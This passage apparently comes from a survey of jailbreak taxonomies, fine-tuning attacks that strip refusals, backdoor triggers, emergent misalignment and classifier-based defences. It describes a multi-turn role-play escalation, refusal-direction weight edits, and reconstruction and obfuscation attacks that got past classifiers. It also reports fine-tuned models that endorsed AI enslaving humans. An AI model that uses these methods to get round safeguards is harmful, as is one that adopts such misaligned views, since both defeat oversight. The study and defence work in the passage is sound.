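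An attack can involve many attempts without being multi-turn, since a search program can start a fresh conversation with a single prompt each time. In a multi-turn attack, the later messages depend on what the model has already said. *SoK* distinguishes attacks that spread the harmful intent over individually harmless turns from attacks in which each turn is more harmful than the last. Both need a service that keeps the conversation's history, and both can get past a filter that reads one message at a time.

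Most of the families can also appear in media other than text. A user can put an instruction in an uploaded picture, or convey a character and a scene through images. Giarrusso and colleagues classify instructions hidden in images under obfuscation, but the instruction's content could belong to another family, such as privilege claims. A detector that reads only typed text would miss these instructions. MLCommons plans to extend its tests to prompts that combine text and images.

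### Three ways to build a taxonomy

Giarrusso and colleagues built their taxonomy around conversations. Other taxonomies are built around published methods or single prompts, and this choice affects what each taxonomy can record.

*SoK* classifies methods from 272 studies. GPT-4.1 helped with a first grouping of the studies by type, medium and the attacker's level of access. The papers were then read and labeled by hand, and the categories were revised several times. The attack taxonomy first divides methods by access, with five groups that need only the public interface and two that need the model's internals. These seven groups contain 22 subcategories. The taxonomy covers more than jailbreaks, since it includes fine-tuning attacks and weight edits. A method gets every label that applies, because a single dominant label would hide combinations.

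*SoK* also has separate taxonomies of defences and of the weaknesses that attacks exploit. Separating attacks from weaknesses is useful because the same procedure can exploit several weaknesses. The researchers caution that the labels do not establish why a model failed. They also found that a single method can change how classes compare. On the open models, attacks that used another language model to search for prompts seemed to have an advantage, but this reversed when the researchers left out one of those attacks, GPTFUZZER.

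MLCommons published a stricter scheme in February 2026. Its purpose is benchmarking, where testers need to know which kinds of attack they have covered and whether a later version of the test covers the same ones. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, set six requirements for such a taxonomy:

- It covers only attacks made with a single prompt.
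- Its top level divides attacks by mechanism, not by the harm they cause.
- Each prompt belongs to exactly one of the lowest-level classes, called leaves.
- Each branch divides by one stated rule.
- Each class has examples that testers can run.
- The classes cover the main ways of getting past safety training.

To build the taxonomy, the MLCommons team searched academic databases and public code collections for attacks from 2015 to 2025. They drafted a tree of classes and tried to assign each attack to one leaf. When an attack fit two leaves or none, they first tightened the definitions, then split or merged classes only if that failed. They repeated this until every collected attack fit exactly one leaf.

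The classification has four families. Perturbation changes the wording of a request but keeps its meaning. Encoding abuse hides the request in a code or an unusual format. Overt carriers explicitly tell the model to drop its rules or adopt a persona. Composition and ordering covers prompts whose effect depends on how their parts are arranged, such as a harmless scenario that leads into a harmful request.

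| | Giarrusso and colleagues | *SoK* | Maple and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What gets a label | A conversation | A published method | A single prompt |
| Main source | Student attacks and earlier taxonomies | 272 studies | Literature search, 2015–2025 |
| Size of the attack taxonomy | 7 families, 31 techniques | 7 groups, 22 subcategories | 4 families, 8 categories, 17 leaves |
| Labels per item | Several | Several | One |
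| Attacks over several turns | Included | Included | Excluded |

The three schemes classify some attacks, such as adversarial suffixes, very differently. Maple and colleagues class suffixes as perturbations, and *SoK* puts them under optimisation with access to the model's internals. Giarrusso and colleagues list such triggers under encoding and obfuscation, but when a student's attack relied mainly on a ready-made one, they put it in a separate category for automatic attacks. Two studies could therefore report different success rates for "obfuscation" just because one includes suffixes and the other does not.

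Having more classes does not settle such questions. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) arranges attacks from 932 studies in a taxonomy with 507 leaves, about 30 times as many as MLCommons has. Of the 507, 106 come from a model of possible threats rather than from the studies. A taxonomy this large is useful for finding gaps in benchmarks, which was its purpose, but would be hard for a person to apply to individual conversations.

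Giving each prompt only one label lets testers report a separate success rate for each class and compare it with the rate in the next version of the benchmark. But Maple and colleagues keep the classes from overlapping partly by excluding prompts that combine techniques when none clearly dominates. The current taxonomy could therefore omit many prompts, given that most of the students' dialogues in Rome needed several labels, although those were conversations and not single prompts.

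Maple and colleagues judge that their own taxonomy meets all six requirements, that Giarrusso and colleagues' taxonomy meets three, and that an earlier version of *SoK* meets two. The requirements describe what a single-prompt benchmark needs, so a low rating does not make a taxonomy less suitable for other uses. For example, a provider that monitors real conversations needs labels for attacks that span several turns.

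### Do people agree on the labels?

A taxonomy is only reliable if different people give the same attack the same label. To encourage this, Maple and colleagues gave each branch a single deciding cue and each leaf a definition, an example and notes on what to exclude. Two people can still follow these rules and disagree about which technique in a mixed prompt is dominant. Independent labellers would have to classify the same prompts to find out how often this happens. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* reports higher agreement between human raters than its developers expected, but those raters were judging whether replies were harmful, not which class an attack belonged to.

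Giarrusso and colleagues give no figure for labelling agreement in the main text of their paper. This matters because some techniques in their dataset are closely related. For instance, their taxonomy separates telling a model to ignore its instructions from telling it to think freely, and a labeller could easily confuse the two. The researchers also note that one technique in the conflicting-goals family overlaps with cognitive overload.

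### Does a taxonomy improve detection?

Giarrusso and colleagues tested whether their taxonomy helped GPT-5, an OpenAI model released in 2025, recognise jailbreaks. They used 91 dialogues in which the attack had succeeded, leaving out attacks on the system prompt because the user's intent in those was a matter of opinion. GPT-5 was given only the user's messages and had to name the jailbreak technique or label the conversation benign, first without the taxonomy and then with it.

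| Result for the 91 successful attacks | Dialogues |
|---|---|
| Detected both times | 58 |
| Detected only with the taxonomy | 13 |
| Detected only without the taxonomy | 2 |
| Missed both times | 18 |

The taxonomy raised the detection rate from 65.9% to 78.0%. It changed the result for 15 dialogues, 13 of them for the better, which would be unlikely by chance (sign test, p ≈ 0.007). The gain was largest for attempts to make the model state falsehoods and minimal for requests that could cause non-physical harm.

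However, all 91 dialogues were attacks, so the experiment measured only the true-positive rate. Many of the 31 listed techniques resemble things that ordinary users do, so the list could also make a detector flag more harmless role-plays and urgent requests. In that case, the taxonomy might have done little more than lower the detector's threshold. To rule this out, researchers would have to run the same test on harmless dialogues, preferably ones that contain fiction, encoded text and appeals to authority.

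In a second, harder test, GPT-5 saw the conversation up to the model's final reply and had to identify which techniques were about to succeed. It found 22% of the correct families on average without the taxonomy and 26% with it. For the more specific techniques one level down, the figures were 14% and 20%. The comparison is somewhat uncertain because the researchers had to match GPT-5's own descriptions to their categories when it did not have the taxonomy. GPT-5 could often tell that a conversation was an attack, but it was a poor substitute for a human labeller because it missed most of the labels that people had assigned, even with the taxonomy.

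### One attack under three schemes

Suppose a user proposes a crime novel and asks the model to play a retired burglar who is training an apprentice. The first few exchanges are about the character's past. The apprentice then asks about the work, and each question is slightly more technical than the last. The user praises the earlier scenes and points out that the character has already explained similar things. By the last turn the story has almost disappeared, and the user asks for the burglar's method as a list of steps.

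In the taxonomy by Giarrusso and colleagues, this conversation has four labels from three families: role-play, fictional framing, gradual escalation, and persuasion, which covers the reminder of earlier answers. The labels apply to the whole conversation, so they do not show that the persuasion began only after the first technical questions.

*SoK* has labels for hiding intent in a story, for gradual escalation and for exploiting a model's susceptibility to role-play. Its separate taxonomy of weaknesses adds fictional scenarios, adopted personas and contextual ambiguity, which includes shifts in meaning over several turns. This is the fullest description of the three, but it requires about six labels.

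The MLCommons scheme excludes the conversation because it has more than one turn. Classifying the messages separately would not help, since the early ones contain no harmful request and the last one, read alone, is close to a plain request. A tester could compress the story into one prompt, which would need a single class. The prompt would belong with the overt carriers if the persona seemed dominant, or under composition and ordering if the harmless scenario leading up to the request seemed more important.

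Either label alone would omit something the developer needs to know. If a report listed the attack only as role-play, the developer might train the model on more examples of harmful role-play in single prompts. An attacker could then drop the burglar character, present the same questions as interviews for a history of crime, and escalate as before. If the report listed only escalation, the developer would not learn that the fiction may have made the first technical question seem acceptable.

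Giving an attack several labels preserves this information but does not show which technique made the attack work. Testers could find out with controls, as *Jailbroken* did. They could ask the same series of questions without the character, then keep the character and make the final request in the first turn. If the attack still worked without the character but failed in a single turn, escalation would matter more than the character. Recording every technique and the turn in which it first appears would make such tests easier to design. Anyone who needed one label per attack for a benchmark could still pick the dominant technique from that record.

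## How do fine-tuning and weight editing remove safety training?

An attacker who changes a model's weights has to succeed only once, unlike one who uses a jailbreak. Removing safety training this way can take very little additional training, and developers sometimes weaken it by accident when they fine-tune a model on ordinary data.

### The 2023 experiment

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) measured how further training affected refusals. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could train only through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose weights Meta had released. They tested the models on 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories based on the two companies' usage policies. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of replies that scored 5. The openly harmful training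 examples did not overlap with the test instructions.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7B-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples that teach obedience, with no harmful content | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
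| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (ordinary questions about images) | Not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset had its own system prompt, which the researchers kept the same before and after training.

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten openly harmful examples cost less than $0.20. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) concluded that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones, even though customers never get direct access to the weights.

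The test requests had the same framing as the obedience examples used in training, so the figures do not measure how often the models would have answered plain requests. But the original models often refused requests with that framing, so the training did cause the change.

Fine-tuning on ordinary data did less damage to safety training. In both models, it weakened refusals of requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning more than refusals in other categories. Qi and colleagues suggest that the original safety data may have covered these subjects less well, or that the pretraining text may have been unbalanced.

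### Why so little training is enough

Fine-tuning changes the weights so that the replies in the training examples become more likely. If θ stands for the original weights, training looks for the change Δθ that minimises

−Σ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here sᵢ is the system prompt in example i, uᵢ is the user's message, aᵢ is the desired reply and p is the probability that the model gives that reply. The sum covers only the new examples. Unless some of these examples are refusals, nothing in the formula preserves the model's old refusals, and training will weaken those refusals if that makes the new replies more likely.

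Weakening a model's safeguards does not require much change. The model has already learned most of what it needs for a harmful answer during pretraining, so the attacker only has to stop it from withholding that knowledge. Training it on a few examples of answered harmful requests can be enough to make it answer others. The attack used 100 or fewer examples, whereas safety training had used thousands or millions, and Qi and colleagues took this difference as a sign that safety training makes only surface-level changes.

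Later research on refusal supports that view. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), a study of why models keep or lose safety behaviour, describes two findings that would explain the fragility: shallow safety training and the refusal direction. A small change to the opening tokens or to that direction could greatly affect refusals without changing much else.

If the opening tokens are the weak point, protecting them during fine-tuning should preserve refusals. Two groups tested constrained fine-tuning, which limits how far training can change the model's predictions for those tokens. In *Learning to Stay Safe*, Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) trained five open models on harmful data. Attack success rates reached about 97% after ordinary fine-tuning but only 4% to 14% after constrained fine-tuning.

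Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) found weaker protection from constrained fine-tuning in *Surgery*, a paper on a different defence. They trained Llama-3-8B on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful and the rest school mathematics problems. The model gave unsafe replies to 27.6% of harmful instructions after ordinary fine-tuning and 17.6% after constrained fine-tuning. Changes to the opening tokens therefore seem to explain much of the loss of safety, though how much depends on the model and the data.

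The same study shows that a model can become less safe while losing little of its other abilities. When all 1,000 examples were mathematics problems, the model solved 67.2% of test problems and gave unsafe replies to 15.1% of harmful instructions. With 10% harmful examples, it still solved 64.7% of the problems, but its rate of unsafe replies nearly doubled. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* that a provider who checks only whether the model can do its intended task would not notice that it had become less safe.

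Researchers have not settled which part of a model is damaged most. A model processes text through a series of layers, and *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning disrupts refusal most in the middle and later layers. Liu and colleagues conclude that the earlier layers matter more for learning from harmful examples. These findings may not conflict, because *RefusalGuard* tracks changes in the directions that represent refusal, while Liu and colleagues measure how the model distributes its attention over the text.

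Adding refusals to the fine-tuning data restores some of the lost safety. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 safety examples with the 100 openly harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after fine-tuning was 23.0%, compared with 91.8% without the safety examples. With the Alpaca data, 250 safety examples reduced the rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, and 1,000 reduced it to 22.1%. In every case, the model remained less safe than before fine-tuning.

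### Do newer models lose their refusals as easily?

*Learning to Stay Safe* tested five models newer than those in the 2023 experiment, and harmful training removed their refusals at least as completely. The models have 3 to 8 billion parameters and come from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-3.5 families. Their attack success rates were between 0.3% and 8.7% before the harmful training and between 96% and 97% afterwards.

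Those figures come from one set of harmful requests, and the models did not become equally unsafe on every test. Goel and colleagues also report a harmful score for each of five benchmarks, where a lower score is safer. After ordinary fine-tuning on harmful data, the average score was 0.85 on HarmBench but only 0.31 on PROBE-Bench. A success rate close to 100% on one benchmark therefore does not mean a model will answer every harmful request.

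All five models came out in 2024. Liu and colleagues also used models from that year, and Akram and colleagues used Llama-2. These 2026 experiments show that the weakness persisted beyond the first generation of chat models, but they do not measure how easily the largest models of 2025 and 2026 would lose their refusals. Researchers have studied emergent misalignment, a different effect of fine-tuning, in some 2025 models, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B.

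### Classifying the methods by what an observer would see

A provider that runs a fine-tuning service can inspect the training data, but someone who downloads a modified model may have only its weights. The classes below describe what an observer would find if they had everything the attacker used. The last column gives the closest match in *Surgery*, which divides harmful fine-tuning into explicit, implicit and injection attacks.

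| Class | What the observer would see | Class in *Surgery* |
|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful data | Harmful requests paired with harmful answers | Explicit |
| Hidden harmful data | Examples that look harmless but teach the model to comply, or a few harmful ones among many harmless ones | Any of the three, depending on how the data work |
| Ordinary data | Examples of a normal task, with no sign of an attack | Implicit |
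| Harmful reward | Prompts and a scoring rule that favours harmful replies | Explicit, judging by one listed attack |
| Weight edit | Altered weights and no training examples | None |

**Openly harmful data** is the easiest class to recognise because each example shows what the attacker wants the model to do. The examples do not have to cover every subject, since models in the 2023 experiment that were trained on a few harmful requests also answered many others.

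**Hidden harmful data** takes several forms. One is a small share of harmful examples mixed into a large dataset. If the share is 1%, a reviewer who reads 50 random examples has about a 60% chance of seeing no harmful ones. Another is examples that teach a general habit, as the obedience examples did. No moderation system that Qi and colleagues tried flagged any of the obedience examples.

A dataset can also teach a model a backdoor, which makes it misbehave only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger phrase. Its harmfulness rate was 4.2% on requests without the trigger and 63.3% on the same requests with it. Safety testing without the trigger would have revealed little wrong with this model.

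Fine-tuning on **ordinary data** can weaken a model's safety without anyone intending it. An observer would see nothing suspicious in the examples, and the developer might not either. Qi and colleagues warned that an attacker might exploit this by searching for the harmless datasets that weaken refusals most. Such a dataset could look the same as one a developer chose in good faith, so an observer would need evidence of intent to tell an attack from an accident.

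**Reinforcement learning with a harmful reward** does not need example answers, because the model learns from the scores its own replies receive. If the scoring rule rewards harmful compliance, the same procedure that developers use to strengthen refusals can remove them. Someone checking only for harmful answers in the uploaded data could miss this attack, because the harmful instruction may be in the scoring rule. Liu and colleagues list one attack of this kind, HarmRLVR, but do not test it.

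**Weight edits** change the model by calculation instead of training. For example, someone with a copy of the weights can identify the refusal direction and alter the weights so that the model no longer uses it. Customers of a fine-tuning service can't do this because they don't have access to the weights. The observer would find only that the weights differ from the published version, since there would be no harmful answers or training run to find.

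An edit of this kind works well only if the attacker has found the part of the model that controls refusal. Removing the usual direction had a large effect on many chat models from 2023 and 2024 but little effect on GPT-OSS-20B. Fine-tuning does not depend on finding the right direction, because training can adjust any weights that make the new replies more likely. It may therefore work better against models with several separate refusal mechanisms, although the studies described here did not compare the two methods directly.

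Training and editing overlap. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* cites an attack that undid safety training by training only a small set of added weights, leaving the original weights unchanged. Someone who received only the finished model might not be able to tell whether such a change was trained or calculated directly.

### How the classes compare with those in *Surgery*

In *Surgery*, Liu and colleagues divide attacks on fine-tuning services into three classes. Explicit attacks add openly harmful examples to the training data, implicit attacks weaken safety with examples that seem harmless, and injection attacks plant a backdoor. The classification does not need a class for weight edits, since users of these services can only upload data.

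Their separate class for backdoors is useful because it describes how the finished model behaves. A backdoored model can pass an ordinary safety test, while a model that no longer refuses any harmful request will usually fail one. The table above lists backdoors under hidden data, so anyone using it should also record whether the harmful behaviour depends on a trigger.

The implicit class is less clear because Liu and colleagues define harmful fine-tuning attacks as deliberate but list a paper on accidental misalignment under this heading. Grouping attacks with accidents makes sense when a provider only wants to preserve refusals, because both can require the same protection. It is less helpful when a provider is deciding whether to close a customer's account.

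Reinforcement learning also fits this classification poorly. The paper lists HarmRLVR as an explicit attack, which it defines as adding a small number of harmful samples to a dataset. That definition does not cover attacks where the scoring rule causes the harm.

Wang and Luan use a much broader class that groups harmful fine-tuning with data poisoning and jailbreaks, because in all three the attacker uses data to change how a model behaves. This class does not distinguish changes that end with the conversation from changes that stay in the weights. Weight edits also fit it poorly, because the attacker changes the model directly rather than through data.

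### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also make a model harmful without removing its refusals. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks. Each reply in the training data was code with a security flaw that the reply didn't mention. As expected, the trained model wrote insecure code on more than 80% of similar tasks.

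It also gave harmful replies to harmless questions unrelated to programming. In some replies it said that AI should enslave humans, and in others it praised Nazi ideology or gave violent advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on one narrow bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour in unrelated areas.

Betley and colleagues measured this misalignment by asking a set of open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and having another copy of GPT-4o judge the answers. The trained model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. These percentages apply to a small set of selected questions, and the researchers caution that the results may not predict how much harm a model would cause in practice.

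Three control groups help to identify the cause. The researchers trained one group of models on secure code and another to comply with harmful requests. They trained the third on the same insecure code, but in examples where the user explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. None of the three groups showed similar misalignment. In a post about the original 2025 experiment, Betley, Tan and colleagues report ten training runs with the insecure code and six for each control, so the difference did not come from a single unusual run.

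Training on data other than code can also cause misalignment. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to continue lists of numbers. They had generated the lists with a model instructed to be evil, then removed those instructions from the training data. The lists often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The trained model gave some misaligned answers, especially when the format of a question resembled the training data. Other researchers trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice, and those models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time.

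### Why it differs from a loss of refusals

A model that has lost its refusals gives harmful help when a user asks for it, whereas a model with emergent misalignment may give harmful answers even to harmless requests. In direct comparisons, models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, while models trained to comply with such requests answered them but did not become broadly misaligned. A test that counts only refusals could therefore miss emergent misalignment.

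Base models provide further evidence that the two effects are separate. Betley and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on the insecure code, and it also became misaligned. This model had not received the later training that normally teaches refusals, so losing that training cannot explain the result.

The base model had a higher misalignment rate than the chat version, but the comparison is uncertain. The base model answered every question with code, so the researchers had to present the questions as part of a web application. This made it hard to separate misaligned answers from the insecure code the model had learned to write.

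### What causes the behaviour to spread?

The control in which users asked for insecure code suggests that the apparent intention behind the training examples matters. It is deceptive to hide a flaw from someone who wants working code, but not to supply a flawed example for a class. Betley and colleagues propose that the model learns from this intention as well as from the code, and so learns to act like an assistant that means harm in its other answers too.

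Studies of activations give some support to this idea. In later work that Betley and colleagues review, researchers split a model's activations into features and looked for those that grew stronger during the harmful training. One feature represented a "toxic persona" and also became active when users asked about subjects other than programming. Other researchers found directions in the activations that they could add or remove to change how misaligned a model was. If several kinds of bad behaviour depend on the same features, training that strengthens one kind could strengthen the rest.

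*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) compared activations before and after narrow fine-tuning. Fine-tuning shifted activations in similar ways on the training prompts and on unrelated test questions, with moderate to high overlap. Activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could also help predict how aligned the answers would be afterwards. The outcome therefore seems to depend partly on what the model had learned before fine-tuning, which could help explain why the same data affect models differently.

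It is less clear whether a model could learn the narrow behaviour without the broader effect. Zhang and colleagues varied the training schedule but found no strong run that learned the task equally well and stayed better aligned. Betley and colleagues tracked Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct during training and found that its ability to write insecure code kept improving after the misalignment appeared, so stopping training early would not be a simple solution. However, *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites research on avoiding the broader effect by penalising changes in the model's predictions. A model may therefore be able to learn only the narrow behaviour, even if ordinary training tends not to produce that result.

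The proportion of bad examples also matters. In one study that Betley and colleagues review, emergent misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure. The same study found that further training on a small number of harmless examples, even from a different subject, greatly reduced the misalignment. Loss of refusals can require a much smaller proportion, since 10% harmful data was enough to raise the rate of unsafe replies in *Surgery*.

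## How can an attempt be detected from the prompts and replies?

Early jailbreak filters often looked for statistically unusual text. A small language model estimates how probable each token of a prompt is, given the tokens before it, and the filter flags the prompt if its tokens are very improbable on average. This can catch adversarial suffixes but does little against fluent attacks such as role-plays and paraphrases, and it can flag harmless code or misspelled text. To catch fluent attacks, a detector has to judge what the text is about, and developers usually train a classifier to do this.

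### Training a classifier from written rules

A classifier needs many examples of harmful and harmless conversations, but real attacks are rare and their form keeps changing. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) generated the examples from a list of plain-language rules, which they call a constitution. They used these examples to train separate models that check the chat model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic's Constitutional AI also uses written rules, but to train the chat model itself.

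The constitution lists what to allow as well as what to block. For chemical weapons, the allowed categories include explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications. The blocked categories include acquiring restricted chemicals and scaling up their production. Without the allowed categories, a classifier could learn to block anything that mentions chemistry.

The researchers had a model with no safety training write requests for each category, then harmful and harmless replies to them. Another model removed any refusals. A program then created more examples by translating the existing ones, paraphrasing them, putting them inside known jailbreaks and combining these changes. The researchers also gave the first model descriptions of known jailbreaks and had it write new ones, including long prompts and conversations over several turns. They added harmless text from contractors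 so that the classifier's training data would include plenty of ordinary use.

If a new threat appears, the developer can edit the rules and generate new data without waiting for real cases. The classifier may still miss attacks that do not resemble the generated data. Sharma and colleagues found that, at the same false-positive rate, classifiers caught more attacks when they were larger, trained on more data or, generally, trained on more kinds of variation.

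The 2025 system used two classifiers. The input classifier read the whole prompt before the model answered. After the model generated each token, the output classifier estimated how likely the complete reply was to be harmful. If the estimate crossed a threshold, the system stopped the reply.

Stopping a reply partway makes a single high score decisive, because the user never sees the rest. The training took account of this by gradually replacing the score at each token with the highest score so far:

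pₜ = max(s₁, s₂, …, sₜ)

sₜ is the classifier's estimate at token t, and pₜ is the value that training compares with the correct label. One mistakenly high score early in a harmless reply therefore counts against the classifier at every later token. The researchers did not use the maximum from the start because then only the highest-scoring token would affect the weights, which can make training unstable.

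### What the 2025 tests showed

Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks, which they define as methods that work on the vast majority of harmful requests in a domain. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice needs reliable help with most of them. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten answers is about 0.6%. Real steps are not independent or equally hard, but the calculation shows why an attack that works on some questions is much less useful than one that works on all of them.

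The researchers first tested a strict prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They invited 405 people to attack it, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They scored answers against a checklist of key information, and an answer counted if it scored at least half as high as a typical answer from a model without safeguards.

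None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, although nine contained answers to more than six. When answers had to be as detailed as an unguarded model's, no report had more than five. The highest-scoring reports often relied on very long replies or on rewording a question until it was nearly harmless, so some of these answers were probably less useful than their scores suggest.

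The researchers ran a random tenth of the participants' prompts against different versions of the system to see what each safeguard contributed.

| Version | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No safety training, no classifiers | about 16% |
| Safety training only | about 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Even the unguarded model gave few answers that counted, probably because the participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers. The table is therefore a poor measure of how well safety training works in general, but on these prompts the classifiers provided nearly all the protection.

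The prototype achieved this by refusing about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which would make a product unusable. Sharma and colleagues then built a cheaper version from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, with many more allowed categories, new thresholds and rules that covered only chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, it reduced the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to 4.4% when they used techniques not in the training data. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Refusals rose more noticeably for questions about chemistry.

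The 2025 paper therefore did not show that a single system had both strong resistance to human attackers and a low refusal rate. The researchers tested the strict prototype with human attackers and the practical version with automated attacks. When they applied the improved method to the prototype's subject matter, the resulting system refused about 1.74% of traffic, more than four times the headline figure.

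### Attacks on the gap between the two classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports later tests in which the 2025 design proved vulnerable to two kinds of attack. In a reconstruction attack, the user splits a harmful request into pieces and scatters them through harmless material, such as computer code, for the model to put back together. In an output obfuscation attack, the model disguises its reply, for example by referring to chemicals as food flavourings. The input classifier may miss the harmful request, and the output classifier the harmful answer, because each reads only half of the exchange.

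Sharma and colleagues had partly foreseen this and trained the input classifier to block prompts that set up a code with the model. But a prompt can set up a disguise in many ways, and a reader may need both the prompt and the reply to understand what the reply means.

Such attacks also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues applied two of them to Claude Opus 4 as it answered GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. It scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A jailbroken model may therefore give a harmful answer that is wrong, and a novice may not be able to tell. But because one attack reduced the score much less than the other, attackers may be able to find methods that weaken the model even less.

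### Reading the reply in the light of the prompt

The 2026 researchers replaced the separate checks with an exchange classifier. It first scores the prompt alone, then scores the reply together with the prompt, in batches of tokens as the model writes. It can therefore score a reply about food flavourings differently when the prompt tells the model to use that term as a code. Reconstruction attacks also become easier to spot once the model begins to reassemble the pieces.

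Red-teamers attacked this system and three others to get answers to eight questions about the same kinds of weapon. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if its answers to more than five of the questions scored at least half as high on a checklist as an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Compute, relative to the 2025 design | Share of real traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 red-teaming queries |
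|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 |

The exchange classifier halved the rate of high-risk vulnerabilities, but the counts are small. If every query had the same chance of success against both systems, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The same calculation comparing the last system with the first gives about 15%. The rates alone are therefore weak evidence of an improvement.

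The exchange classifier also did better against the most serious attacks. Four of the 13 vulnerabilities in the older design were universal, meaning attackers could use them to get answers to all eight questions at half the detail, and they took an average of 27 hours to find. The exchange classifier had one universal vulnerability, which took 100 hours to find.

Other differences make the comparison less exact. The older classifiers guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the exchange classifier guarded Claude Opus 4, although Cunningham and colleagues expect this to matter little because the classifiers determine most of a system's robustness. Before testing the two-stage systems, they raised the top reward to $35,000, gave participants practice questions and replaced four of the eight target questions. The higher reward and the practice should lead attackers to find more vulnerabilities, but the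 replacement questions could have been easier or harder than the originals.

The two papers also report different results for the older design. The 2025 paper reports no universal jailbreak in its bug bounty, but Anthropic later wrote that a bounty on the first generation had produced one, and the 2026 red-teamers found four against a rebuilt version. Longer testing, different questions and differences between the versions could all have contributed. A result of "no universal jailbreak found" applies only to the version tested, the group that tested it and the amount of effort they put in.

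### A cheap first stage

The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run than the two older classifiers together. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this with a cascade, in which a small classifier reads every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a larger, more accurate one. The small classifier can wrongly flag many harmless exchanges without annoying users, because a flag leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

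The small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and passed on about 10% of traffic. If reading everything with the large classifier takes 100 units of compute, the first stage takes about 33 and the second about 10, so the first stage uses most of the remaining compute. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. The cascade explains only part of that saving, because a newer large classifier with better engineering would have cut compute to a third by itself.

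A cascade can miss an attack at either stage, and the large classifier checks only what the small one flags. The researchers therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from their internal red-teaming. In the bug bounty, no attack on the two-stage system got the model to answer all eight questions in the required detail. However, expert testers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks against it, using automated tools and substantial effort.

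In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, which adds almost no compute because it scores activations the model already produces. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and blocking depended on a weighted combination of the two scores. This system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. Anthropic estimates that the system adds roughly 1% to the compute for Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system.

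The size of the fall in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% fall by comparing 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper, but the 0.38% was an increase in refused conversations, while the 0.05% is a share of queries. The fall is about a third when measured against the older design as rebuilt for the 2026 tests, which refused 0.073% of traffic. The two-stage system without a probe refused even less, at 0.036%, so the probe's main benefit here was that it needed little compute.

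Other developers also use two stages. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5 begin with a fast classifier that checks only whether the content relates to biology, then send what it flags to a second check that takes more compute. A topic filter is hard to fool by making a request sound innocent, because even innocent requests about biology get the second check. However, the filter also passes on far more harmless traffic when the topic is popular.

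### Why most flags can be false

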